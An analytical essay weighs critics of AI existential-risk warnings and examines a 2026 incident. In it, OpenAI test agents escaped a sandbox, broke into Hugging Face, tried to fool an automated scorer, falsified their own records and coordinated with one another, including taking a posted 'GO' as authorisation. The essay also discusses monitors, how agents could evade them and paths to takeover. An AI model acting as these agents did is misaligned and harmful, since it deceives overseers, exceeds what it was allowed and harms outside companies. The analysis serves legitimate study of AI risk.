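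Reading about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently lower their concern about immediate harms, and in the first study it raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause those too, by 0.18 points. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which hints at distraction. But that result fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and the third and largest study found no such effect.

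These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people can only worry about one thing at a time. But participants can rate every risk nine out of ten, while legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Institutions have narrowed their scope in at least one case, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which left bias and privacy to other assessments.

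The two sides may also be less distinct than the complaint suggests. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). All three are already happening to some extent and could get much worse. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, Merchant (2026) rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity but thinks the fear may help the movement against big technology companies. If it does, the fear would draw attention to present harms.

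Even if critics could show that distraction happens, that would bear on priorities, not on the size of the danger. If money for pandemic preparation came out of a budget for treating malaria, that would be a reason to compare the two, but it wouldn't make a pandemic less likely. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday, adds that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This principle needs some limit, since anyone can invent a disaster and attach a tiny probability to it, but it means that calling a risk "speculative" is not enough reason to drop the subject.

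People who oppose regulation also use the word "distraction". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and technology investor, calling the notion of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most things people can) "a distraction and harmful". Gebru wants more regulation, so she and Krishnan want people to focus on quite different things.

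### Doom as a sales pitch

Some critics also argue that the warnings are advertising. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that when people in the industry say their product could wipe out humanity, they are also saying it deserves unprecedented investment. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* observes that Anthropic regularly warns about AI and then raises tens of billions of dollars.

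Gebru thinks the warnings also carry a political message. In an interview that Duran (2026) published as *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, she describes it roughly like this: if we, the good guys, control the machine god, it will bring utopia, and if you don't let us, it will bring an apocalypse. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that executives market faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves, so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, which normally means that an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it.

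The claim that AI companies benefit from warning about catastrophic risk is partly plausible. A company that says its model is too dangerous for anyone else to handle is also saying that the model is very good, and it would benefit from rules that its smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. But critics of the warnings have interests as well. Fortune (2025) reported that Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture after it warned of an AI-powered cyberattack. LeCun thought the warning was meant to get legislators to limit open-source models, which Meta was releasing at the time.

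Marketing is a poor general explanation for why people warn about AI. Swoboda and colleagues point out that industries usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did. They also cite whistleblowers who complained in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that saw fear as its best advertisement would have little reason to do that. Many signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction were academics or others with nothing to sell. Other people who have warned about AI gave up their jobs. Merchant reports, for example, that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that the leading companies were not acting responsibly. Companies might still profit from fears that their employees sincerely hold, so sincerity doesn't refute Seymour,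 but it does mean that the fear has sources other than marketing.

Bender and colleagues quote Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, which calls "Doomers" and "Boosters" two sides of the same coin. Both groups supposedly believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable and will ultimately be beneficial "if we play our cards right". This fairly describes some people who run AI companies, but it doesn't fit those who want governments to ban the technology, since they must think it can be stopped.

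Some writers on the left accept most of what Gebru says about corporate power but disagree with her about existential risk. Garrison Lovely, in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), argues that AI does pose existential risks and that managing them means taking on the industry's concentrated power. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, tells readers of The Nation to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation. If the companies are as self-interested as Gebru thinks, they are unlikely to spend enough on safety unless forced to.

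The marketing argument is therefore a good reason not to take a chief executive's word for the danger, but it is much weaker against evidence that outsiders can check. *The AI Con* calls that evidence "thin" or even nonexistent, but "nonexistent" is hard to defend now that researchers have watched models resort to blackmail in simulations, however artificial the settings were.

### What "AI" refers to, and whether models understand

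In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues coined it for a grant proposal, and Bender thinks it was a marketing term even then. Today it covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go, transcribe speech and match photographs of faces, as well as large language models. The shared name suggests a single thing that can learn to do anything, but these are separate systems that people built for separate purposes. If that is right, asking what "AI" will do to humanity is a bit like asking what "machinery" will do, because neither word refers to a single technology.

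Bender's other argument is that language models, which she and Gebru helped to name "stochastic parrots" in 2021, only reproduce patterns in how words go together, without grasping what the words are about. People readily miss this because we make sense of language by imagining a mind behind it, even when there isn't one. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published a chatbot called ELIZA, which followed simple rules such as turning a user's statement into a question. His secretary still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Bender also distrusts reports that models can reason, because these extrapolate from scores on particular tests and nobody has a theory of how the models get the right answers.

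In the summer of 2026, mathematics seemed to offer some support for this kind of doubt. OpenAI had published ten new results. One addressed a long-standing question by showing that some groups (a kind of mathematical structure) cannot be approximated by simpler ones in a particular way. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the result stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio, a mathematician at Cambridge, until he read it as he would have read a human's paper. He and some colleagues then found that it was less novel than it had looked, because it combined ideas already in the literature. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorted the results so far into counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove and new applications of known techniques.

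On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and notes that only 21% of the results are counterexamples. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs, but 42% came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues describe as normal in frontier mathematics. They rate at least three of the results as "Fields Medal level", after the best-known prize in mathematics.

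Bender's explanation that people are fooled because they imagine a mind behind the text doesn't apply to a proof checker, which rejects proofs that merely sound right. The problems also had no known answers that a model could have seen in training. Some of the proofs may well combine known ideas, but human mathematicians prove many good theorems that way. Another common dismissal is that the October results have no practical use. Aaronson (2026) replies in *The Mathocalypse* that people who harp on this don't understand what mathematical progress looks like.

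Someone could accept all of this and still say that the models don't understand mathematics. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes theorems and proofs as only the residue of mathematical work, whose real product is human understanding. That may be right about what makes mathematics worth doing, but a system's danger comes from what it outputs. A command that copies files to another computer works because of its form, whether the program that typed it understood the command or only reproduced a pattern. Similarly, a chess program can win without knowing what a king is. Carlsmith's argument requires systems that can make plans and predict what power would let them do, and a system could do both without understanding anything in Bender's sense.

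The mathematical results don't establish that models have dangerous goals, or even that they are as good at other things. The day after the October release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system could be a real step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean in a field where a computer can verify the answers. Nobody can verify a plan for persuading voters in the same way. Marcus's doubt is reasonable, but much narrower than the claim that the models are a parlour trick. Anyone who holds it also has to account for the attack on Hugging Face, though Bender and colleagues recommend an article that denies OpenAI's models "escaped containment" there.

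Some Marxists think scepticism has harmed the left. Villarreal (2026), in *Marxism in the Age of AI*, argues that this scepticism has distorted the analysis of otherwise hard-headed writers, and that current methods are on track to produce AGI "with all the associated risks". Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* similarly argues that the left has been unwilling to engage seriously with AI, even though AI could affect billions of people's livelihoods.

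Bender's argument about products that don't work is stronger. She cites research finding that most work on AI, including proposed regulation, assumes without good evidence that the systems function as their sellers claim. A hospital or an army that relies on a bad system can kill people, and grouping unlike technologies together makes that mistake easier to make. But this danger is in addition to the first, since a landlord's screening software may be useless while another company's model is very capable.

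### The eugenics connection

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of ideologies that they think lie behind the race to build AGI. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians were an early group of transhumanists who wanted to extend life and intelligence without limit. Singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence and transform the world, and modern cosmists hope that people will merge with technology and spread into space. "Rationalism" here refers to the ideas of an online community devoted to better reasoning, in which Yudkowsky was a leading figure. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do the most good, and longtermists think that influencing the far future is a moral priority.

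In Bender's summary, Gebru and Torres's *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) traces the shared lineages and overlapping communities of these ideologies back to the eugenics movements of twentieth-century Britain and the United States. Eugenicists ranked people by their supposed hereditary intelligence and wanted to breed better ones. On Gebru and Torres's account, people who want to build AGI have kept this ranking and now want to create something that ranks above every human, or to enhance people by merging them with machines. They may also treat suffering today as unimportant compared with a future in which vast numbers of simulated people live in data centres across the galaxy.

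Parts of this history are well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a president of the British Eugenics Society. Bostrom and Yudkowsky contributed to Humanity+'s account of the transhumanist movement.

Critics go wrong when they use the history to reject the warnings. Judging a claim false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy, and an essay from the Social Science Research Council comes close to committing it. The essay compares predictions of AI doom with older prophecies of apocalypse, and takes the resemblance to mean that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". But a fear can be both ancient and justified, as the fear of plagues was.

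Statistics is a useful comparison. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced regression, the method Hoes and Gilardi used to analyse their experiments. Researchers use it to measure racial discrimination too. Although Galton's reasons for wanting regression were terrible, anyone can check whether it works.

An origin story can still count against a belief if it shows that people would have held the belief whether or not it was true. Gebru argues this way when she tells Duran that billionaires fear AI because they are so privileged that they can't think of anything else in the world attacking them. If that were the only reason anyone feared AI, the fear could be ignored. How far Gebru's argument applies to researchers depends partly on how their field works, and their arguments and experiments can be judged separately. In 1960, well before most of the TESCREAL movements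 existed, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Villarreal, a Marxist, also worries about AGI for reasons that don't depend on transhumanism.

The thesis is more useful for helping to explain why some of the people who think AGI could end the world are building it. Someone who expects either utopia or extinction, and trusts only their own group to bring about utopia, has a strong reason to build AGI first. These beliefs could make a catastrophe more likely, so Gebru and Torres may have partly explained a risk that Gebru thinks is overblown.

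Critics also help readers notice the values built into some accounts of why extinction would be bad. An argument that depends on trillions of future digital people will not persuade someone who doubts that they would matter, or that they would be people at all. But concern about misalignment doesn't depend on them, because a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill or disempower people who are already alive.

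### Whose existence is at risk

Whittaker's main objection is moral. *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes her as saying that AI systems already threaten or harm low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries on the verge of climate catastrophe. She worries that waiting for "an existential threat that also includes the most privileged person" would imply that harm to everyone else doesn't matter until it matters to that person.

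*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related point about the global South. It doesn't dismiss existential risk entirely, but it questions whether it should rank as the most important risk and whose livelihood is at stake in the fear. Its example of a more immediate danger is misinformation in Kenya, which was causing trouble before large language models.

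Gebru told Duran about a conversation that shows how a definition can have the effect Whittaker objects to. In 2015, she asked Elon Musk why he worried about AI as an existential risk when surely climate change was the existential risk. Musk replied that climate change would not kill every single human, but AI could. By that standard, a disaster that killed 300 million people in poor countries wouldn't qualify if the survivors recovered. Swoboda and colleagues suggest using "existential risk" primarily for human extinction, which would exclude such a disaster even more clearly. A ministry that funded only work on existential risks would therefore fund nothing to prevent it.

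That conclusion doesn't follow from the definition, though. A fire brigade can plan for a fire that would destroy the whole city and still take house fires seriously. And if an AI catastrophe reached everyone, the people on Whittaker's list would probably suffer first. They have the least money for protection, such as the billionaires' bunkers that Gebru herself mentions, and the least influence over anyone who could help.

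Whittaker is right to criticise anyone who would wait to help people until the threat became universal, but researchers on AI catastrophe mostly want action before any such threat arrives. Her argument is best read as one about priorities. It gives a strong reason to count the people a policy helps today, and not to put a risk first just because it is called "existential". It can't establish how likely it is that everyone will be in danger later.

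### Care and responsibility

Some feminist critics think that talk of extinction reveals a lack of care. Care ethics, a branch of feminist moral philosophy, starts from the fact that people depend on each other and asks who is meeting whose needs. From that point of view, there is something very wrong with an executive who says a product might kill everyone but keeps making it. Saying "AI could wipe us out" also makes extinction sound like an outside threat, such as an asteroid, when particular people are choosing to build the systems.

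Bender describes how computers already help people avoid responsibility for decisions. She draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who identified four causes: so many people work on a system that no one seems to be in charge, software licences deny liability, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and the computer is easy to blame. A company whose model did something terrible could use all four as excuses and add that the model had gone rogue.

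This is a good criticism of how some people talk, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a reason not to study the danger. The political theorist Joan Tronto lists competence as an element of good care, alongside attentiveness, responsibility and responsiveness. By that standard, a ferry company that refused to consider sinking because its captains were responsible people would be failing its passengers. The same person can ask both who chose to build a system and what it might do after its builders lose control of it.

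Swoboda and colleagues examine a stronger version of the criticism, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. On this view, AI can threaten humanity only in combination with human failings such as greed, recklessness and poor regulation. We already have good reasons to reduce those failings, so there would be little need to spend much on studying scenarios in which AI takes over. Swoboda and colleagues reply that several research groups might each publish harmless findings that become dangerous when someone combines them. If a defender of the argument calls that a human failing too, then every technological accident counts as one, and the argument is no longer useful for deciding what to do. Working out which failings matter most may also require studying the takeover scenarios.

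Swoboda and colleagues consider a similar argument about "checkpoints", which holds that people will have many chances to stop, such as when they decide whether to build a dangerous system, automate the whole economy, give AI access to weapons, or switch it off. Some critics add that an AI system would need people to supply its energy and chips, and so would want to preserve us. Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are nearly useless, because a superintelligence could hack its way to resources, persuade people to help it, or leave copies of itself elsewhere.

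That reply depends in large part on the definition of superintelligence, because a mind that greatly exceeds ours at almost everything would also be good at evading our controls. Against a less capable system, restricting access and keeping a working off switch could help a great deal. But Swoboda and colleagues are persuasive about the earliest checkpoint, the decision whether to build the system at all. People would have to recognise the danger in advance and then agree to stop, even though competitors could make money by carrying on. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause work on their most powerful models for six months, and none of the leading companies did. A critic who cares about responsibility can ask who made that decision at each company and who had the authority to overrule them.

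## How do the rival accounts explain the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Researchers who worry about loss of control saw this as the kind of event they had predicted for years. Critics of the industry replied that no machine had "gone rogue" and that a company had run a dangerous test badly. These accounts are partly compatible, since a careless company and a misaligned system can both contribute to the same attack. The two groups still disagree about whether stronger systems would be safe if companies were careful.

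### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It gave them ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in attacking flawed software, and intended the agents to work offline. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release caused most of the trouble.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and admitted responsibility on 21 July.

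On 26 August OpenAI published a full account of the attack, as did METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups that had investigated at its request. The two groups found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that 700 of these had joined the attack. The figures cover only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI defined as in scope (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

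The investigators also found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had initially thought they were trying to steal the answers. But the agents had found a way to produce answers within hours, and they expected the scorer to detect that they had cheated. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. None of this improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how they had got the answers.

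Reports of similar incidents soon followed. *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'* (Salvaggio, 2026) links to reports that Anthropic's models had got into three companies' systems during tests and that a Meta model had hacked another company. *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (Gebru and Bender, 2026) remarks that Anthropic disclosed its incidents proudly, while Meta disclosed its own reluctantly.

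### What caused the agents' behaviour

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called the attack a wake-up call about loss of control. He told Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, that no human was in the loop, nobody intended the attack, and it did real harm. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, he says the word "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than malicious goals of the model's own. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, rejects even that use of the word, saying, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Hobbhahn replies that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do it.

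Hobbhahn has the stronger argument. OpenAI asked the agents to solve exercises, but they spent nearly all their effort deceiving a scorer and falsifying their records, which is misalignment in a fairly ordinary sense. It is harder to call the attack a full loss of control. OpenAI had failed to notice what its agents were doing, but it began shutting down the tests on 19 July after an alert led to an investigation, and nobody has shown that it could not have stopped them earlier.

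In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, the artist and critic Eryk Salvaggio argues that OpenAI turned off the models' safety mechanisms, gave them impossible tasks with no way to quit, and left them a route to the internet. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on their message board. Salvaggio says that if you optimise a model to break into software, you should expect it to do so.

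Salvaggio also objects to talk of 1,200 agents, because they were mostly one model run many times. This usefully corrects the idea that 1,200 independent minds reached the same decision. But it isn't especially reassuring because, as Salvaggio points out, running a thousand copies can mean repeating one mistake a thousand times.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) contains evidence for both explanations. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them, and the training rewarded this. OpenAI had also trained some agents to work together on shared tasks, and it believes this is why others began communicating without permission. So the company's choices produced the behaviour, although nobody there wanted it. OpenAI illustrates the problem with the example of the boat that went round in circles.

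Salvaggio fits the two explanations together using a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking the "intentional stance" means predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and aims, while taking the "design stance" means predicting it from what the system is for. Salvaggio often finds it useful to ask what a model is trying to do, but thinks it is a mistake to ask only that. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic, worries that competition is making companies drop safety precautions, but describes the model as an independent actor without asking how that competition shaped it.

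In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, Justin Cappos, a professor at the university, combines both sides. He says that models pursue their assigned goal by any means available unless someone trains them not to, and that competition gives companies little reason to impose safety controls on their own. An engineer could act on the first claim and a legislator on the second.

### A network with borrowed goals

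The attack also supports the relational theorists, because OpenAI found that agents had adopted goals from one another. One agent recognised that it had no permission to attack a real company, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. An investigator who studied only the first agent might have concluded from its scruples that it was safe.

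But the network didn't fully determine what each agent did. Some agents read the same messages and refused to take part, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical". A relational account therefore has to explain what differed between the agents that joined and those that refused, and Suchman's advice to trace differences within a network is relevant to this. It also has to explain what the group was working towards. Some agents gave up on their own exercises and started collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the others, which is roughly what instrumental convergence would predict.

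More surprisingly, some agents volunteered to end their own runs early for the benefit of the rest, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. An agent that cared only about finishing its own exercise should have avoided this. The behavior makes sense if the agents had come to pursue the goal as a group, in which case investigators would need to ask whether the group, rather than any one agent, would resist being shut down.

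### Who is responsible

Gebru and Bender think the hacking incidents are mainly about poor security, and that the phrase "rogue model" shifts responsibility from the maker to its product. The introduction to a Turkish translation, Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), adds that the phrase advertises the software as superhuman and helps the company avoid answering for what it did.

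In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026) complains that the apology in OpenAI's first announcement doubled as an advertisement for a system so advanced that it had hacked a real company by accident. OpenAI also brought Hugging Face into a programme that offers its models for cyber defence. On this account, OpenAI described an ordinary failure with awe, though Klonick doesn't claim that the company staged the attack. David Hoffman, a professor at Duke University, similarly calls the attack a failure of governance and not a "rogue AI" moment, in a summary by Cahoon and Sparacino (2026).

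The facts that came out in August mostly support the charge of negligence. By late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who dealt with a related security problem in July didn't know what these observations meant. OpenAI already had software that monitors what agents write as they reason, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company now accepts that the attack should never have happened.

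OpenAI can be fully liable for the attack even if its agents are misaligned and did something it didn't intend. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* compares the AI to a bear. If a bear escapes from a zoo because a keeper left the gate unlocked, the zoo should pay for the damage, even though nobody wanted the bear to escape or knows what it was thinking. The zoo also needs to find out how strong the bear is and whether it has learned to open gates. "It went rogue" is a poor excuse in any case, because a company that says it can't predict what its product will do has given a reason for more precautions.

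The excuse might still work in practice because the law is weak here. Klonick notes that most existing and proposed rules for AI don't apply to tests inside a company, and that it isn't clear who would be liable to Hugging Face. One bill proposed a kill switch the day after OpenAI's disclosure, but a kill switch would not have helped during the week when nobody at OpenAI knew the agents needed to be switched off.

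OpenAI also controls most of the evidence. It hasn't published the exact instructions it gave the agents, which matters a great deal to anyone who thinks the agents only did what they were told. It has also said little about what happened between 13 and 19 July, when agents gained full administrator access to one of its own research clusters. Feminist scholars often ask who gets to know what, and who decides, which is useful here. Researchers who study loss of control have just as much reason to want the missing records.

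### The charge of denialism

The journalist Casey Newton thinks many of the sceptics are avoiding the subject. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* in July after posting on the social network Bluesky about the attack. Some users replied that it was a marketing stunt. Others said that software has no intentions, so there was nothing to worry about, or that the models had merely imitated hacker stories in their training data. Newton calls all three replies "invitations to stop thinking about AI".

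The charge is fair against the first reply. OpenAI's agents committed what looks like a crime against another company, Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement, and such an incident seems very unlikely to help sell software to banks. The third reply may be partly true, but knowing that the agents got the idea from science fiction is of little use to a company whose data they have just stolen.

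It is less fair to the more careful critics. Salvaggio accepts that a machine whose text runs programs has acted in the world, whether or not it has intent, and worries about what such machines can do. Klonick concedes that the safety community can plausibly claim vindication. Newton accepts much of these critics' case, including that AI companies are responsible for how their models behave and that attributing intent to a model can let people escape blame.

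The same distinction should be applied to the complaint about anthropomorphic reporting. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), Anika Collier Navaroli describes a young relative who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password to play a game. Nobody would say that the child had "escaped containment". Navaroli also quotes the Associated Press, which told journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand" and that journalists should report what a system does and who built it.

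This is good advice, but the story is still alarming when reporters follow it. A reporter could name the company and attribute no feelings to the machine by writing that OpenAI's software broke into another company during a test that OpenAI was not properly monitoring, and tried to falsify its own records. Navaroli's comparison is misleading only because the child did no harm. If the child had broken into the hotel office to change the records, the family would want to know what the child was likely to do next.

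Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, written with Nobel Suhendra, offers the more philosophical objection that what looks like rebellion is a limit to the models' intelligence. In Archer's view, a truly general intelligence would reconsider a plan that had become absurd, but language models can't, because they are "plot extenders" that continue whatever story they have been given.

The agents that hacked for days without improving their score fit this description well. Those that refused fit it less well, since they seem to have noticed that the plot had gone wrong. Even if Archer is right about the rest, a powerful system that can't tell when its plan has become absurd is very close to what Carlsmith and others fear. Archer agrees that such systems are risky, so the disagreement is partly about the word "rogue".

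### Would better security have been enough?

The two accounts conflict here. Klonick concludes that someone left the door open and that Congress should "regulate the door". If poor security is the whole problem, companies with good security could safely run much stronger models.

OpenAI's tests give this view some support. After the attack, the company compared agents in the bare test environment with agents that had the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT. With the ChatGPT setup, the agents' tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym was lower by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Joshua Saxe, who worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, thinks OpenAI should probably have completely isolated the test environment.

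"The door was open" is a slight exaggeration, however. The agents got out by using flaws that nobody had known about, and OpenAI says it had checked the test environment. A Georgetown University researcher did say that "the front door was left open", but was referring to other accounts the agents reached, not to Hugging Face. Still, anyone testing how well a system can find unknown flaws ought to assume that it might find some in the test environment itself.

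A hundredfold reduction may also leave a substantial risk. Suppose that one agent in ten would attack outside systems without the extra safeguards, and one in a thousand with them. If 1,200 agents run independently, the chance that at least one attacks is still about 70%. One might be enough, because these agents passed on what they discovered. Copies of one model won't be fully independent, which makes it more likely that none will attack, but also more likely that many will attack at once.

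More seriously, monitoring works best on agents that don't hide anything. OpenAI's monitors read what the agents write while they reason. These agents wrote down their plans quite openly, but also tried to falsify their records, mostly without success. METR and Redwood used GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse the transcripts and could not rule out that it had misled them. Better security against today's agents might therefore fail against agents that are better at deception. Companies also can't keep every agent offline, because customers want agents that can use the internet.

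Better security would probably have prevented this attack, and OpenAI had no good reason to do without it. But this doesn't show that security alone would be enough for much more capable systems.

### What the attack predicts

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the attack, draws the most alarming conclusion, and Platformer quotes her as writing that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She means that if the number of cooperating agents, their ambition and their deception of people made another jump of the same size, agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's security.

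Her 50% is best read as the impression of someone who has seen a lot of the evidence, since it is not a probability and nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. At the end of August she also made a prediction that is easier to check, that the best agents would probably be capable of setting up such an operation within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. That prediction doesn't cover whether agents will actually set one up or get away with it.

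The accountability reading also implies a prediction, though its supporters rarely state it. If bad practice caused the attack, companies that isolate their tests, monitor every agent and let agents stop when a task is impossible should have no more attacks of this kind, even as their models improve. Several years without such attacks at these companies would strongly support Salvaggio and Klonick. The missing instructions would also strongly support them if they turned out to have encouraged the agents to target anything they could reach.

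Hobbhahn and Cotra's account would gain support if agents did similar things with all those precautions in place, especially on ordinary tasks they were able to finish. Evidence that agents had hidden their plans from a working monitor, or had kept running after someone tried to shut them down, would support it more strongly. There is already some reason to think the tendency isn't limited to OpenAI. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, says no company has a robust solution to it. Britain's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested in a recent study of hacking ability tried to cheat at least some of the time, though cheating on a test is much less serious than taking over a company.

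The incidents at Anthropic and Meta don't favour either side much. They could mean that models from different companies share a dangerous tendency, or that the companies share careless habits. Another attack from a poorly monitored test would be just as ambiguous. A year without reported incidents wouldn't settle the matter either unless companies had to report them, because OpenAI didn't have to publish most of what is now known about the Hugging Face attack.

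## Can feminist philosophy of science judge how beliefs about existential risk are formed?

After the Hugging Face attack, Ajeya Cotra thought AI agents were more than halfway to a takeover, while Kate Klonick thought someone had left a system unsecured. Nobody can yet test whose view is closer to the truth about much more capable systems. In the meantime, people who have to decide what to do about AI can ask how researchers form such beliefs and whether those researchers would notice if they were wrong.

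Feminist philosophers of science have worked on questions like these since the early 1980s. They generally don't think that power decides what is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Social Epistemology* explains that this view would undermine their argument that sexist claims are worse supported than the alternatives. For example, psychologists used to draw conclusions about human beings from studies of men alone, and the feminists who objected were asking for better psychology.

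Feminist philosophers of science have good methods for finding assumptions that a group of researchers hasn't examined. They also use an argument to clarify how likely a disaster has to be before it is worth acting on. But we can't use either to work out how likely an AI catastrophe is.

### Longino's norms and Harding's strong objectivity

The philosopher Helen Longino observes that evidence supports a conclusion only together with background assumptions. People who share an assumption tend not to notice it, so even careful researchers need critics who don't share it. Primatologists, for instance, used to explain much of what they saw by male dominance. Around the time more women joined the field, researchers began to watch female animals more closely and develop other explanations, which anyone could check by watching the animals.

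Longino therefore judges a research community by how it handles criticism, and she proposes four norms. The community needs venues for criticism, such as journals that treat it as real work. It needs uptake, meaning that people respond to criticism and sometimes change their minds. Critics and defenders need shared standards, such as accurate prediction. The last norm is tempered equality of intellectual authority, meaning that nobody's view should prevail because they are rich or hold a senior post. The equality is "tempered" because expertise still counts, so a virologist doesn't have to treat every opinion about viruses as equally good.

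Sandra Harding, one of the founders of standpoint theory, thought the usual idea of objectivity was too weak because it requires researchers to set aside their individual biases but does nothing about the biases their whole profession shares. She proposed "strong objectivity," in which researchers examine their own social position as critically as everything else and start from the lives of people with less power. Standpoint theorists hold that a standpoint differs from a mere perspective because people reach it through political engagement, rather than automatically by being women or being poor.

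### How AI safety researchers came to agree

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, described how people in the field come to share beliefs. They looked at web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community" with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. Building the community and producing the knowledge reinforce each other.

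They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group and reads *Superintelligence* there. The student takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. Longino's worry applies even though nobody has deceived the student, because the people who recommended the book, gave the career advice and wrote the papers might all share an assumption that none of them has examined.

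Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual institutions, leaving behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. By Longino's norms, the results are mixed. The field has plenty of venues for criticism, including forums that are much faster than journals, and sometimes pays for criticism. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a large donor to AI safety, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its own estimates of AI risk. Few academic disciplines offer critics so much money, but the fund would also have chosen the winners, and it collapsed two months later with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it. People in the field have also discussed its mistakes in interviews, which *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports.

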